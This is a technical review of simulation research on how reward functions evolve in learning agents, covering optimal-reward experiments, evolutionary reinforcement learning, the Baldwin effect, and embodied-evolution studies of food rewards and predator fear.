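Sorg and colleagues then hid the worm again and ran the agents for 200,000 steps. With the fitness-based reward, an agent ate fewer than two worms on average over the run. With the best combination of eating and novelty, it ate one about every 13 steps. An agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked since its last meal ate one about every nine steps. So the reward for novelty made up for most, but not all, of the memory the other agents lacked.

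Another of their worlds has a dark room in the middle, where the agent can't tell two squares apart. With a fitness-based reward, the agent kept going in and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward penalized the agent for being in places where its model predicted poorly, so it walked round the room. It ate 0.0895 worms per step, compared with 0.0138 under the fitness-based reward. The same reward function worked in a world where a giant fan blocked the direct route. There the agent ate 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0806 under the best reward for that world and 0.0335 under the fitness-based one. This is evidence that an inherited reward can be useful in worlds that no ancestor has lived in, but it is modest because the two worlds were quite similar.

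So we can't work out the best reward for an animal from its environment alone. A gerbil that remembers well where it has foraged might need a weaker taste for novelty than a forgetful one in the same thicket. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed in experiments that a reward function can be fitted too closely to one learning algorithm and its settings.

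Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from a reward that differs from fitness. Singh and colleagues say that a simple fitness-based reward would be enough for an agent with a long enough life in an unchanging world and a learning algorithm sure to find the best policy. But an animal's losses while it is still learning also count against its fitness. Unlimited computing power wouldn't remove the problem either. AIXI has unlimited computing power and can still underestimate a deadly risk, because it would also need accurate beliefs to start with.

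### When an animal's own judgement is poor

In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why people want food and sex rather than just descendants. They argue that intermediate goals exist because animals lack the knowledge needed to pursue descendants directly. In their example, natural selection can easily make an animal like carrots a little more or less, but can't easily give it knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body. A liking for carrots can therefore reflect information that the animal doesn't have.

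In their model, an agent decides once whether to accept an option, such as a meal. If it accepts, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it refuses, with probability q. It has only imperfect signals about both. It puts a utility of 1 on success and may also put a utility y on eating for its own sake. If δ is its estimate of p − q, it eats when:

y + δ > 0

Suppose a gerbil succeeds with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't. It judges p perfectly, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true q is always 1/3, but the gerbil's impression of q is a random number from 0 to 1. If it cares only about success, it makes many mistakes and succeeds 50% of the time. The best utility for eating is 1/3, which raises its success rate to 52.5%. A gerbil that knew the true q and cared only about success would succeed 55.6% of the time. Adding the same utility for eating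 would harm this well-informed gerbil, because it would then eat every time and succeed only 50% of the time.

The best taste for food depends on the gerbil's errors in judging food, not on how good food is. If the gerbil already understood the full benefit of a meal, selection would have no reason to add anything. The errors that matter are the ones it makes when it is nearly undecided, because only then would a correction change what it does. Suppose that when the gerbil estimates the advantage of eating at δ, the true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. On a typical evening its estimate is 0.4 and the true advantage is 0.3, so it overrates food, but it should eat anyway. When its estimate is 0, the true advantage is 0.1, so it is too reluctant to eat. The best y is 0.2, because the gerbil is then undecided at δ = −0.2, where the true advantage averages zero.

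If the gerbil's estimates contained almost no information, the best y would be enormous. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why we can't go without blinking for more than a few seconds. We are unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking is a good idea.

They explain temptation in a similar way. A hunter may have good information about the dangers of today's hunt but not about whether it is safe to skip a meal, since a famine could come next year. Selection should therefore favour relying mostly on the hunter's judgement about whether to hunt, but a stronger incentive to eat when the meat is already there. In one of their examples, the best extra utility for eating is 1/8 when the food must be hunted and 3/8 when it is already there. A utility of −1/4 for leaving visible food uneaten would produce this difference, and would feel much like temptation.

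The same approach gives a reason for fearing some dangers more than others. If each crossing of a swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite and is otherwise uneventful, someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no warning and has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 crossings. A poisonous mushroom that killed 2 in 1,000 of those who ate it and made the rest ill would be deadlier, but almost everyone who ate it would survive and could learn from the illness to avoid it. An inherited fear is therefore more useful for snakes than for mushrooms.

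Samuelson and Swinkels support their theory mainly with everyday examples like these, which it explains well but which don't test it. Their agent uses its utility to make one decision and never learns from it, so y isn't a reward signal in the strict sense. They cite a complementary argument by the economist Arthur Robson that does involve learning. An animal must find out which foods are useful where it lives, and if it cares only about descendants, it has too few births to learn from. Rewards for certain nutrients give it a much larger sample.

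### Intrinsic and extrinsic rewards

Psychologists call a motivation *extrinsic* if it comes from a specific result, such as food, and *intrinsic* if it comes from the activity itself. According to Singh and colleagues, the term "intrinsically motivated" first appeared in 1950, when Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward. Hungry rats will also sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating.

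In the simulations, the same search produced both kinds of reward as parts of the same reward function. Barto and colleagues conclude that the two lie on a continuum, depending on how directly a behaviour is related to evolutionary success. Sex is more directly related to it than childhood play, but neither is the same as leaving descendants, so strictly speaking every inherited reward is indirect.

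This account explains well why both kinds of reward exist, but how directly a reward leads to fitness doesn't match the ordinary use of "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" very well. The 2009 paper calls the reward for water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic. Yet opening a full box can lead to a meal in the next step, while a drink is at least five moves away from a meal. We probably call drinking extrinsic because it satisfies a bodily need, however long it takes to affect fitness. Directness fits the words better in the version with empty boxes, where the benefit of opening them could be thousands of steps away.

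### The experimenter's fitness function

An obvious objection is that the researchers wrote the fitness function F, so they have only moved the designer's role from choosing rewards to choosing what counts as success. Singh and colleagues call eating a "surrogate" for reproductive success, and say they could just as well have counted procreation.

A good defence of the general argument is that it doesn't depend on any particular F. The learner never receives F, which only determines which reward functions are kept. In nature, births and deaths can make this selection without anyone calculating a score. Whatever F measures, a learner with a short life or a poor model may do better with a reward for something else.

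The simulations help to explain rewards for water, opening boxes and novelty, but not why food itself is rewarding. Their fitness measure, F, counted meals, so the fitness-based reward already included a reward for eating. A simulation that explained the reward for food would have to count births instead of meals, and give food the role that water has in the hungry-thirsty world.

The researchers also decided what a reward could depend on. A penalty for thirst could emerge only because they let the reward functions respond to thirst. Their search also compared reward functions much more reliably than natural selection does, because it averaged each one's results over many separate lives. A gerbil with a slightly better reward function lives only once, and a jackal may kill it before it reproduces. The simulations show which rewards would be worth having, but not whether selection can find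 them through individual births and deaths. Testing that requires simulations with no stated fitness function.

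## How did the first simulated agents evolve their own judgement of outcomes?

*Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes a population of learning agents in a simulated world with no stated fitness function. It appeared nearly two decades before the experiments with hungry and thirsty agents. Agents that found enough food could reproduce, and agents that starved or met too many predators died. Each agent inherited its own way of judging its situation and learned from that judgement. The paper calls this method *evolutionary reinforcement learning*.

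According to the survey *Learning and evolution* (1999), an animal's senses supply a huge amount of information, but this information is only a very indirect guide to how well the animal is doing or how it should change. Evolution might be able to turn it into a reward.

### Two inherited networks

Each agent has two small neural networks, which receive the same inputs. The *evaluation network* turns them into a single number, E, for how good the agent's situation is. The *action network* turns them into a move. One step of learning goes like this:

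1. The evaluation network scores the present situation.
2. The action network produces a move, with some randomness.
3. The evaluation network scores the new situation.
4. The reward signal is the change in the score: r = E(new situation) − E(old situation).
5. If r is positive, the agent adjusts its action network to make that move more likely in that situation. If r is negative, it makes the move less likely.

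Suppose a gerbil's evaluation network gives its present situation a score of 0.40. The gerbil runs left, sees a seed within reach, and the score rises to 0.46. The reward is +0.06, so the gerbil becomes more likely to run left from that spot. If a jackal then appears and the score drops to 0.20, the reward is −0.26, and the gerbil becomes less likely to repeat whatever it did just before.

The agent uses only the sign of r, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. It also repeats each adjustment up to 20 times, so a single experience can have a large effect. After a success, it stops once its action network produces the same move again, and after a failure, once the network produces a different one.

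A reward r equal to the change in a score resembles potential shaping, in which gains and losses cancel when an agent goes round a loop. They may not cancel if the agent learns only from whether r is positive or negative and ignores its size. Three small rises followed by one large fall would then count as three successes and one failure, so an agent could in principle learn to walk in circles.

The evaluation network never changes during an agent's life. The agent's offspring inherit slightly mutated copies of this network and of the action network the agent was born with, so they inherit nothing the agent learned.

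### How long the populations survived

Ackley and Littman compared agents that both learned and evolved with agents that did only one, agents with fixed random networks, and agents that moved at random. Their chapter left out many of the simulation's settings and gave no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo therefore rebuilt the simulation with their own settings in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

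Their world is a grid of 100 squares by 100, with plants, trees, walls and carnivores. Moving costs 0.3 units of energy and a plant restores up to 100, the maximum, so an agent can make about 333 moves between meals. A carnivore's attack or a collision with a wall takes away a tenth of full health. Agents can hide from carnivores in trees, and need 60 units of energy to reproduce. Each trial ended when every agent was dead, or after 2,000 steps. The researchers ran 4,000 trials of each version:

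| Version | Average survival of the population (steps) | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

Combining evolution and learning did best, but this is weak evidence that agents evolved good judgement. Agents in the learning-only version inherited nothing, so selection can't have improved their evaluation networks, yet they survived almost as long. A possible reason is that a random evaluation network has a fair chance of scoring a nearby plant as good, and an agent with such a network will learn to approach plants. Adding evolution extended the population's survival by only about 60 steps, and some of that may have come from better action networks.

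Evolution without learning did worse than random movement, perhaps because 2,000-step trials allow few generations. In trials this short, the design of the learner mattered more than whether it could evolve. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also tried agents that used a short list of adjustable rules in place of each neural network. With learning alone, populations of these agents lasted 1,149 steps on average, longer than the neural agents with both learning and evolution.

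### Judging a world without labels

Batali and Grundy criticized Ackley and Littman's experiment for a different reason. The evaluation network's inputs included the agent's own health and energy, which determine whether it dies or reproduces. A network that simply gave both inputs positive weights would already evaluate outcomes fairly well.

Real animals sense their own hunger and injuries, so it was realistic to give the simulated agents similar signals. But by choosing those signals, the programmers had solved much of the problem in advance, because a new lineage starts with no information about which of its many signals matter for fitness.

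Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller had shown in 1991 that very simple agents could discover some of this. Their agents' networks had only three nodes, yet they evolved to detect features of the environment that went with fitness and to learn from them, though the task suited the networks closely. Todd and Miller also found that agents didn't simply make more use of their internal reward as it became more accurate. This might be because learning doesn't help at either extreme of accuracy. A gerbil that could smell perfectly which seeds were good would gain nothing by learning which colours go with good seeds, while a gerbil with no sense of smell would have no way to learn the colours.

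Batali and Grundy wanted to vary the difficulty of the problem systematically, so they built three abstract worlds, each with 16 states and four actions. In the world they call *count-flip*, a state is a row of four digits, such as 0111, and each action flips one of the digits. The agent's fitness depends on how many 1s the new state contains:

- two 1s add 1 to its fitness
- three or four 1s subtract 1
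- no 1s or a single 1 leave it unchanged

From 0111, the agent can flip any of the 1s to reach a good state, but flipping the 0 takes it to 1111, which is bad. The agent receives only the four digits, not its fitness, and no digit is labelled as "energy" or as part of its body.

The main type of learning agent again had an evaluation network that stayed fixed for life and an action network that changed. The evaluation network scored each new state between 0 and 1, and the agent treated any score above 0.5 as a success. In each generation, 60 agents practised for 100 or 500 rounds, meeting every state once per round. Fitter agents were then more likely to pass on mutated copies of their original networks. Unlike Ackley and Littman, Batali and Grundy wrote the fitness function themselves, but they used it only to choose parents.

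They measured the accuracy of the evolved judgement by how closely the evaluation network's scores correlated with the true fitness of the states, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. These are the averages from ten runs in each world, after 200 generations:

| World | Fitness without learning | Fitness with 100 rounds of learning | Fitness with 500 rounds | Accuracy of judgement (100 rounds) |
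|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.685 | 0.598 | 0.627 | about 0.25 |
| Mod-inc | 0.447 | 0.461 | 0.499 | about 0.4 |
| Small-world | 0.441 | 0.576 | 0.632 | just over 0.7 |

A moderately accurate judgement can evolve without labelled inputs, but learning reliably raised fitness only in *small-world*. For learning to raise fitness, the improvement it brings has to outweigh the mistakes agents make while learning.

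It doesn't in count-flip, because an agent can be born with a simple rule: add a 1 if there are few, and remove one if there are many. *Mod-inc* is hard for all agents. An action adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the state's number, and fitness depends on the remainder when the result is divided by 3, which is difficult for a small network to work out from binary digits.

In small-world, fitness follows a pattern that repeats every four states, while the effects of actions depend on a pattern that repeats every three. Each pattern is fairly easy to pick up, but the right action depends on both. Batali and Grundy argue that learning helps by splitting the problem. Evolution can build an evaluation network that recognises the good states, so each agent needs to learn only which actions lead to them. If this is right, an inherited reward is most useful where it is easier to recognise a good outcome than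 to know in advance how to bring it about.

### Useful distortions

Even in small-world, the evolved judgement remained well short of perfect accuracy, and 500 rounds of practice per life didn't improve it. Batali and Grundy looked inside individual agents and found that some of the errors helped.

In small-world, states 0, 4, 8 and 12 add 1 to fitness, states 1, 5, 9 and 13 subtract 1, and the others are neutral. One agent from the 200th generation gave all four good states scores close to 1 and all four bad states low scores. But it also gave high scores to three neutral states: 0.992 to state 2, 1.000 to state 10 and 0.745 to state 14.

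The benefit appears in state 12, where the agent's actions can take it only to state 13, which is bad, or to states 14 and 15, which are neutral. If its evaluation network had given high scores only to good states, every action would have counted as a failure, and the agent would have had no reason to prefer one to another. Because the network overrated state 14, the agent learned to go there instead of to state 13, where it usually went before learning.

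The agent usually missed an available gain from only two states, both times because of the same errors. From state 7 it could have reached state 8, which is good, but it learned to go to state 10, which it overrated. From state 11 it could have reached state 12, but it learned to go to state 14, which it also overrated. Overall it still did well. At birth, its most likely actions led to a good state from five of the 16 states and to a bad one from four. After learning, they led to a good state from ten and to a bad one from none. The best possible policy would reach a good state from 12.

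The distortion makes sense for this learner, which divides outcomes into only successes and failures. The world has three levels of fitness, so the learner has to misclassify some neutral states. An agent that could learn from finer differences might not need the distortion.

However, almost the same distortion evolved in a second type of agent, which learns to predict the evaluation network's exact score for each action. An accurate evaluation network would have given this agent a reason to prefer a neutral state to a bad one. Batali and Grundy suggest that overrating neutral states also helps because the agent visits them more often and learns better what to do there. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from tracing the choices of individual agents. A more direct test would be to give the same agents an evaluation network that matched the true fitness values and see whether they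 did worse.

A third type of agent learns to predict the state each action will lead to, then picks the action whose predicted state scores highest. After 200 generations, one such agent's predictions were mostly wrong, even though it had trained on what actually happened. It predicted that nearly every action would lead to a state numbered 8 or higher. These errors did less harm than they might have, because states eight apart in small-world have the same fitness, and the agent's evaluation network needed sensible scores for only half the states. In state 0, where the four actions lead to states 1, 2, 3 and 1, the agent predicted states 9, 10, 9 and 9. It scored state 10 higher than state 9, so it chose the second action, went to state 2, and avoided the bad state 1.

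Batali and Grundy attribute this to the order in which the networks evolved. In the early generations the evaluation networks were poor, so accurate predictions gave no advantage. Selection favoured any pair of networks whose errors happened to complement each other, and later improvements built on those pairings. Such an agent's evaluation network was an unreliable guide to what was good for it, although the agent as a whole behaved sensibly.

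### When learned behaviour becomes innate

Learning in small-world became less necessary over the generations. The first generation gained nothing from practice because its evaluation networks were random. By generation 20, agents improved as they practised. By generation 400, score-predicting agents did better at birth than those of generation 20 did after 100 rounds of learning.

This is the *Baldwin effect*, after James Mark Baldwin, who described it in 1896. Suppose young gerbils have to learn to hide when they hear a jackal bark. Learning keeps enough of them alive for the habit to matter. A gerbil born with a slight tendency to hide will learn faster and face fewer risks while learning, so it will tend to leave more young. Over many generations, selection can turn the learned habit into an instinct, even though no gerbil passes on what it has learned.

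Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated the effect in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) for abilities that require many traits to be right at once. Suppose a gerbil needs 20 yes-or-no traits to be right and gains nothing from 19. A newborn with random traits has about a one in a million chance of getting them all right. But if its genes set ten of the traits correctly and leave it to try out the other ten, it has only 1,024 combinations to test, which it might manage in one lifetime. Selection can then favour the ten correct genes, which would have been useless to a gerbil that couldn't learn. Hinton and Nowlan conclude that a single learning trial can help the evolutionary search almost as much as producing a new organism. Batali and Grundy point out that the experimenters told these learners when they had found the answer, so the learners didn't need an evolved judgement of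 their own.

Learned behaviour also became innate when agents had to judge outcomes for themselves. In Ackley and Littman's world, over runs of more than three million steps, agents at first had to learn to approach plants, but later generations did so from birth. Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi saw the same gradual change in their 1993 "auto-teaching" networks, which have extra nodes that produce a teaching signal. This signal isn't strictly a reward, because it specifies what the network should have done rather than scoring what it did. According to Batali and Grundy, the evolved signals were unpredictable but useful, much like the distorted judgements in their own agents.

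As behaviour becomes innate, selection does less to keep the evaluation network accurate. Ackley and Littman called one form of this *shielding*, in which a good inborn action network protects a bad evaluation network from selection. For example, a gerbil that flees jackals from birth seldom gets close enough to learn much about them. If its evaluation network scored a nearby jackal as *good*, the error might do little harm and could persist for generations.

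In one experiment, Batali and Grundy gave every newborn a random network for choosing actions, so the agents inherited only their evaluation network. The agents did much worse. But those that learned to predict scores evolved more accurate evaluation networks than when they also inherited the action network, because they could no longer rely on instinct. An evolved reward can therefore be least accurate where the animal's inborn behaviour is best.

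These worlds are unusually favourable to instinct because each action has the same effects in every generation. When the best action changes between generations, as it does for the gerbil when the seeds move, there is lasting selection pressure to keep the inherited reward accurate.

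## Which rewards evolve when only birth and death do the selecting?

The hungry-thirsty experiments counted meals as fitness, so they assumed a reward for food. Yuji Kanagawa and Kenji Doya, of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, have studied how such a reward could evolve. Like Ackley and Littman, they relied on births and deaths for selection. They first asked whether agents would evolve to like food, and later whether prey would evolve to fear predators.

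### Evolution without a judge

Their method comes from *embodied evolution*, in which robots or simulated agents reproduce while they operate. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm stops at the end of each generation, scores every candidate and copies the best ones. In embodied evolution, no central authority chooses the parents (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018, *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*). For example, a robot might pass its genes to any robot that comes within range, so genes spread if they help robots meet others or keep running. Many researchers still score the robots on a task, but when they don't, all the selection comes from the environment.

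Doya had already used this method to study rewards. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007) had robots learn basic survival skills during their lives, while evolution adjusted their reward functions and learning settings. The robots could reproduce only by exchanging genes with a partner, and their chance of having offspring depended on how much energy they had at the time.

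Elfwing and Doya (2014), in *Emergence of Polymorphic Mating Strategies in Robot Colonies*, ran 70 such simulations of 1,000 generations each. The robots learned from scratch to capture batteries and to mate by pointing their infrared ports at each other. Those that learned to mate sooner had more offspring, and how quickly they learned depended strongly on their evolved rewards. But the researchers had fixed a reward of +1 for capturing a battery and for mating, so the robots didn't have to discover that these were good. The evolved rewards were a form of potential shaping, which can speed up learning but doesn't change which policy is best.

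Kanagawa and Doya removed the fixed rewards. In their simulations, eating could turn out to be a reward or a punishment.

### How an agent lives, breeds and dies

In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) built a flat, walled world where round agents move using two motors. Each agent sees only the 120 degrees in front of it and can distinguish food, walls and other agents. It eats by touching food with its front.

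The energy budget resembles the one in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*. Each item of food adds 1 unit of energy. An agent uses 0.001 units per step to stay alive and up to about 0.002 more to move, depending on how hard it pushes. One item of food therefore lasts 1,000 steps at rest and about 300 at full power.

At every step, each agent has some probability of dying:

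probability of death = hunger term + 0.0000002 × e^(0.000004 × age)

The hunger term rises as the agent's energy falls. The other term, for ageing, doubles about every 173,000 steps. In the standard world, agents lived for only 6,310 steps on average, so hunger must have killed most of them.

Each agent also has some probability of producing a child, without needing a mate. This is the formula from the later study of fear, where E is the agent's energy:

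probability of birth = κ / (1 + e^(ζ − βE))

An agent's probability of having a child at each step rises with its energy along an S-shaped curve, up to a maximum of κ. ζ and β set where the rise happens and how steep it is. (In the formula printed in the 2024 paper, the probability falls as energy rises, but the text describes a rise.) In the 2024 study κ was 0.0004, so even a very well-fed agent had a child only about once every 2,500 steps. The child appears near its parent, if there is room, and takes 40% of the parent's energy.

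When only birth and death select, nobody scores or ranks the agents. In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) also evolve reward functions, but they keep a reward function only if the agent trained on it scores at least as high on it as every other agent.

In the 2024 study, the reward signal at each step was:

r = w_food × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (motor output)

The two reward weights, w_food and w_act, stay fixed throughout an agent's life. A child inherits both with random changes. Half of these changes are smaller than 0.02, but about one in 80 is larger than 1. The child starts with a random policy and improves it with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, updating it once every 1,024 steps.

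A child with a negative food weight learns to avoid food, so the better it learns, the sooner it starves. If the weight is positive, the child learns to find food and is more likely to live long enough to pass the weight on.

### Food became rewarding, and sometimes movement did too

Kanagawa and Doya did five runs of 10.24 million steps, or 300 to 400 generations each. Each run began with 50 agents whose reward weights were random numbers close to zero, so eating was about as likely to give an agent a slightly negative reward as a slightly positive one. Among the last 5,000 agents in each run, almost all had positive food weights, and most of these weights were above 4.

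To see what mutation would do without selection, the researchers also changed the weights at random 100 or 1,000 times. These weights stayed near zero at first and then spread out in every direction, so food was as likely to count as bad as good.

The sign of the evolved food weights is better evidence of selection than their size, because random mutation alone could make the weights large. Over 300 generations, mutations like these would move half of all lineages more than 6 units from where they started, ignoring the limits of −10 and 10 that the researchers set. The weights were positive in all five runs, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if each run counts as one observation. That is roughly the right way to count, since the last 5,000 agents in a run are all fairly close relatives. Food weights were also positive in a larger world, in one where the food kept moving, and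 in worlds with poor or poisonous food as well as the normal kind. Together these results make it very likely that selection favoured a reward for food.

The movement weights became slightly negative in three runs. The researchers had expected this, since a penalty for moving saves energy. In the other two runs the weights became strongly positive, even though moving burns energy and helps an agent only if it leads to food.

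Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving helps the very young. A newborn with a random policy may not touch any food for a long time, and until it does, it can't learn anything from its food weight. A reward for moving gives it something to learn from straight away, and an agent that moves more will bump into more food. This is plausible given that an average life of 6,310 steps has room for only six updates to the policy. The average agent ate about one item per 1,000 steps, just enough to replace the energy it would use lying still, so it was using up the energy it got from its parent.

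The same reward hinders an agent that has already learned to forage. At one meal per 1,000 steps, a food weight of 4 brings in an average of 0.004 per step. A movement weight of 1 brings in 0.01 per step for a motor output of 1, and motor output can go far above 1. The agent therefore gets most of its reward from moving. The researchers conclude that future simulations should let rewards change between childhood and adulthood.

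### When food is easy to find

Kanagawa and Doya then varied how hard it was to find food. They changed the size of the world while keeping the supply of food the same, or concentrated the food in one place:

| World | Average life (steps) | Items eaten per 1,000 steps | Evolved food weight | Evolved movement weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,310 | 1.0 | Positive, mostly above 4 | Strongly positive or slightly negative |
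| Larger | 5,718 | 0.8 | Positive | Similar, but a little lower |
| Smaller | 120,668 | 4.5 | Slightly positive, rarely large | No clear direction |
| Food around the centre | 74,318 | 3.9 | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Food moves from corner to corner | 6,794 | 1.0 | Positive | Mostly negative in all five runs |

In the small world, where food was plentiful, the weights hardly evolved. The researchers' explanation is that agents there can eat enough whatever their rewards are, so selection barely favors one set of rewards over another. This is probably part of the reason, but agents in the small world also lived about 19 times as long as those in the standard one, and the standard settings capped the population at 200. The same 10 million steps must therefore have included far fewer generations, and so far fewer mutations. One could separate the two explanations by running the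 small world until it had also gone through 300 generations.

The last row of the table is the most informative about learning. Once the agents had eaten 1,000 items, the food moved to the next corner, so no inherited habit of going to one place could work for long. Life was about as hard as in the standard world, but the strongly positive movement weights disappeared. Kanagawa and Doya argue that learning mattered more in this world and that it favoured rewards that save energy.

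Selection shaped the rewards for other foods much less exactly. In one experiment, a quarter of the food capacity was for poor food worth only 0.2 units. The weights for normal food were always strongly positive, but those for poor food ranged from negative to positive. Disliking poor food could be useful if it leaves more time to look for better food, but this can't explain why the weight for poison was positive in most runs, even though eating it lowered an agent's energy. Kanagawa and Doya give the loss as 0.4 units where they describe the world and as 0.6 where they describe this experiment. They more likely used the second figure, but on either figure a piece of poison cancels about half the energy from a meal.

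They compare these varied weights to personal preferences, and conclude that evolution determines the most important reward while the others drift. Mutation alone can easily move a weight several units from zero, so some populations may have come to like poison by accident and survived because they liked normal food more.

### Fear and company

Charles Darwin observed that finches on the Galápagos islands, which had evolved without predators, were not afraid of people. This suggests that predators cause fear to evolve, but nobody can rerun the finches' history with predators added. In their study of fear (2025, revised 2026), Kanagawa and Doya added a second species to the simulation and let the rewards of both evolve.

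Predators are 1.4 times as wide as prey. They catch prey by touching them with the front of their bodies, and gain 60% of the victim's energy. Prey need 20 to 30 units of energy to reproduce, while predators need 240 to 260, so a predator has to eat dozens of prey for each child. The reward function has two new terms:

r = w_eat × (items eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (effort) + 0.1 × w_prey × (closeness of the nearest visible prey) + 0.1 × w_pred × (closeness of the nearest visible predator)

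Effort runs from 0 to 1. Closeness is 0 when the agent sees nothing of that kind and 1 when it is touching one. For a prey animal, a negative w_pred works like fear and a positive w_prey works like enjoyment of company. Suppose its weight for eating is 10 and its weight for predators is −20. Seeing a predator at a closeness of 0.5 reduces its reward by 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 1 per step, so ten steps cancel out the reward from a meal.

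In the standard setting, eating became rewarding for both predators and prey in all five runs. Prey always evolved to like movement and, in most runs, the sight of other prey. Predators nearly always evolved to like the sight of other predators, perhaps because following one leads to places with more prey.

Prey evolved a fear of predators in three of the five runs. In the other two (random seeds 2 and 4), most prey had a positive weight for seeing predators and a strongly positive weight for seeing each other. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that living in groups protected these prey well enough that they didn't need to avoid predators individually. The predators in these two runs evolved almost no liking for the sight of prey, possibly because the prey came to them.

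A split of three runs to two could easily happen by chance. The mutations in this study are also larger, and a weight not under selection would typically drift about 15 units from zero, in either direction, over the roughly 500 generations of prey in each run. So the signs alone do not show that selection favoured fear. Evidence for that has to come from how the prey behaved and what happened when the researchers changed the predators.

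Seed 1 is useful here because two kinds of prey lived side by side. About five million steps into the run, the family tree of the prey split into two large branches:

- One branch mainly had positive weights for seeing predators. Its members lived in larger groups.
- The other had negative weights both for predators and for other prey. Its members were more often alone, and turned away more sharply when a predator was close.

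So the inherited weights led to different learned behaviour. The solitary, fearful branch started smaller but overtook the other between eight and nine million steps. Kanagawa and Doya found similar splits in other runs, including seeds 2 and 4, and conclude that grouping and escaping can coexist as strategies.

The fearful branch may instead have been slowly replacing the other. Elfwing and Doya's robot experiment shows how to test this. In one of their colonies, some robots (foragers) always went for a visible battery, while others (trackers) would wait behind a potential mate until it turned around. Elfwing and Doya mixed the two kinds in fixed proportions, 100 times for each proportion, and counted offspring. Foragers did better than trackers when they were rare and worse when they were common, so selection would push back whichever kind became too common. The two did equally well at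 about 25% foragers. The same test on the two branches of prey would show whether fear and company hold each other in balance.

### Better hunters and less food

Kanagawa and Doya also varied the width of the predators' mouths, which determined how accurately the predators had to aim. With larger mouths, the average number of prey fell from about 398 to 331, while the number of predators hardly changed. Prey that faced larger mouths evolved stronger fear, a stronger liking for company and a weaker reward for eating. This trend is better evidence for selection than the five standard runs, because random drift would not be expected to follow mouth size.

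Less skilled predators can also make fear more common among prey. In one experiment in the 2025 version of the study, the predators' reward weights stayed close to zero, so they never learned to hunt well. Compared with prey in the standard setting, more of these prey had negative weights for predators, and those with positive weights had fewer children. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that clumsy predators are easier to avoid. Fear is useful only if the animal can act on it, so it may evolve around very poor hunters because escape works, and around very good ones because mistakes are so dangerous.

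The two versions of the study also differ on how fear relates to a liking for company. In the 2025 version, the researchers concluded that the liking for company evolves first, and that fear doesn't evolve without it when predators are evolving too. In the revised version, the branch that came out ahead in seed 1 combined fear with a dislike of company.

With less food, prey evolved more negative reward weights for seeing each other, presumably because neighbours compete for food. Their fear changed little, which the researchers attribute to scarcity making life harder for both species.

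These comparisons leave out runs in which a population died out. Kanagawa and Doya kept five of six runs with the largest mouths, excluding one in which the predators went extinct, and only five of 13 with the richest food supply. Wanting five complete runs for each setting is reasonable, but the exclusions could bias the results. For example, if very fearful prey tend to starve their predators, the runs with the strongest fear would be the most likely to be excluded. With the richest food supply, the reported weights come from the minority of runs in which no population died out, so they may not reflect what usually evolves in that setting.

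### Why agents came to like pitfalls

To test whether any danger would have the same effect, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls. An agent that touched one lost 10 units of energy, a serious injury given that prey in the main experiment typically hold only 10 to 20 units. The agents' reward weight for seeing pitfalls could evolve, and it became positive in all five surviving runs.

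The 2025 version attributes this to food left uneaten near the pitfalls. New food appeared at random all over the world, but agents crowded together in the safe areas and ate most of the food there. A pitfall was therefore a sign of food, and agents that liked pitfalls more had more offspring, although more than 80% of agents in this world eventually died by running into one.

The same thing could happen in the gerbil's thicket. Suppose a snake never leaves one bush and the other gerbils keep away, so seeds pile up there. A young gerbil with an inherited attraction to the snake would find the seeds early and might raise several litters before the snake caught it. Its lineage could do better than that of a gerbil that stayed in the crowded, picked-over part of the thicket.

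Kanagawa and Doya take the result as a sign that active hunting is important to the evolution of fear. That is possible, but pitfalls also differ from predators in other ways. They do not kill outright, sneak up from behind, or become more dangerous as the agents adapt, and being near other agents offers no protection from them. Food also piles up around them because they stay in one place. Any of these differences might have prevented fear from evolving. Experiments could test them separately with pitfalls that drift, pitfalls that kill at once, or a world where food never grows near a pitfall. The last test would be the most useful because it would remove the benefit of going near the danger without changing the danger itself.

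These agents also had so little chance of becoming wary because their reward function has no term for injury or lost energy. An agent that hits a pitfall and survives loses at least half its reserves but gets no negative reward for the collision. Only its weight for *seeing* pitfalls could teach it to keep away, and selection had turned that weight into an attraction.

### Does innate fear replace learning from death?

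Kanagawa and Doya argue that "an innate fear of predators is necessary for survival" because an animal can't learn from its own death, but their simulation supports a weaker conclusion.

It shows how an inherited reward *can* work. A prey animal with a negative weight for predators receives a penalty every time it sees one, while it is still alive and can change its behaviour. It inherits the penalty but still has to learn how to escape with its own body and in its own surroundings. In effect, the deaths of earlier prey produced a signal that it can learn from during its own life. The fearful branch in seed 1 did learn to turn away from predators more sharply than the other branch.

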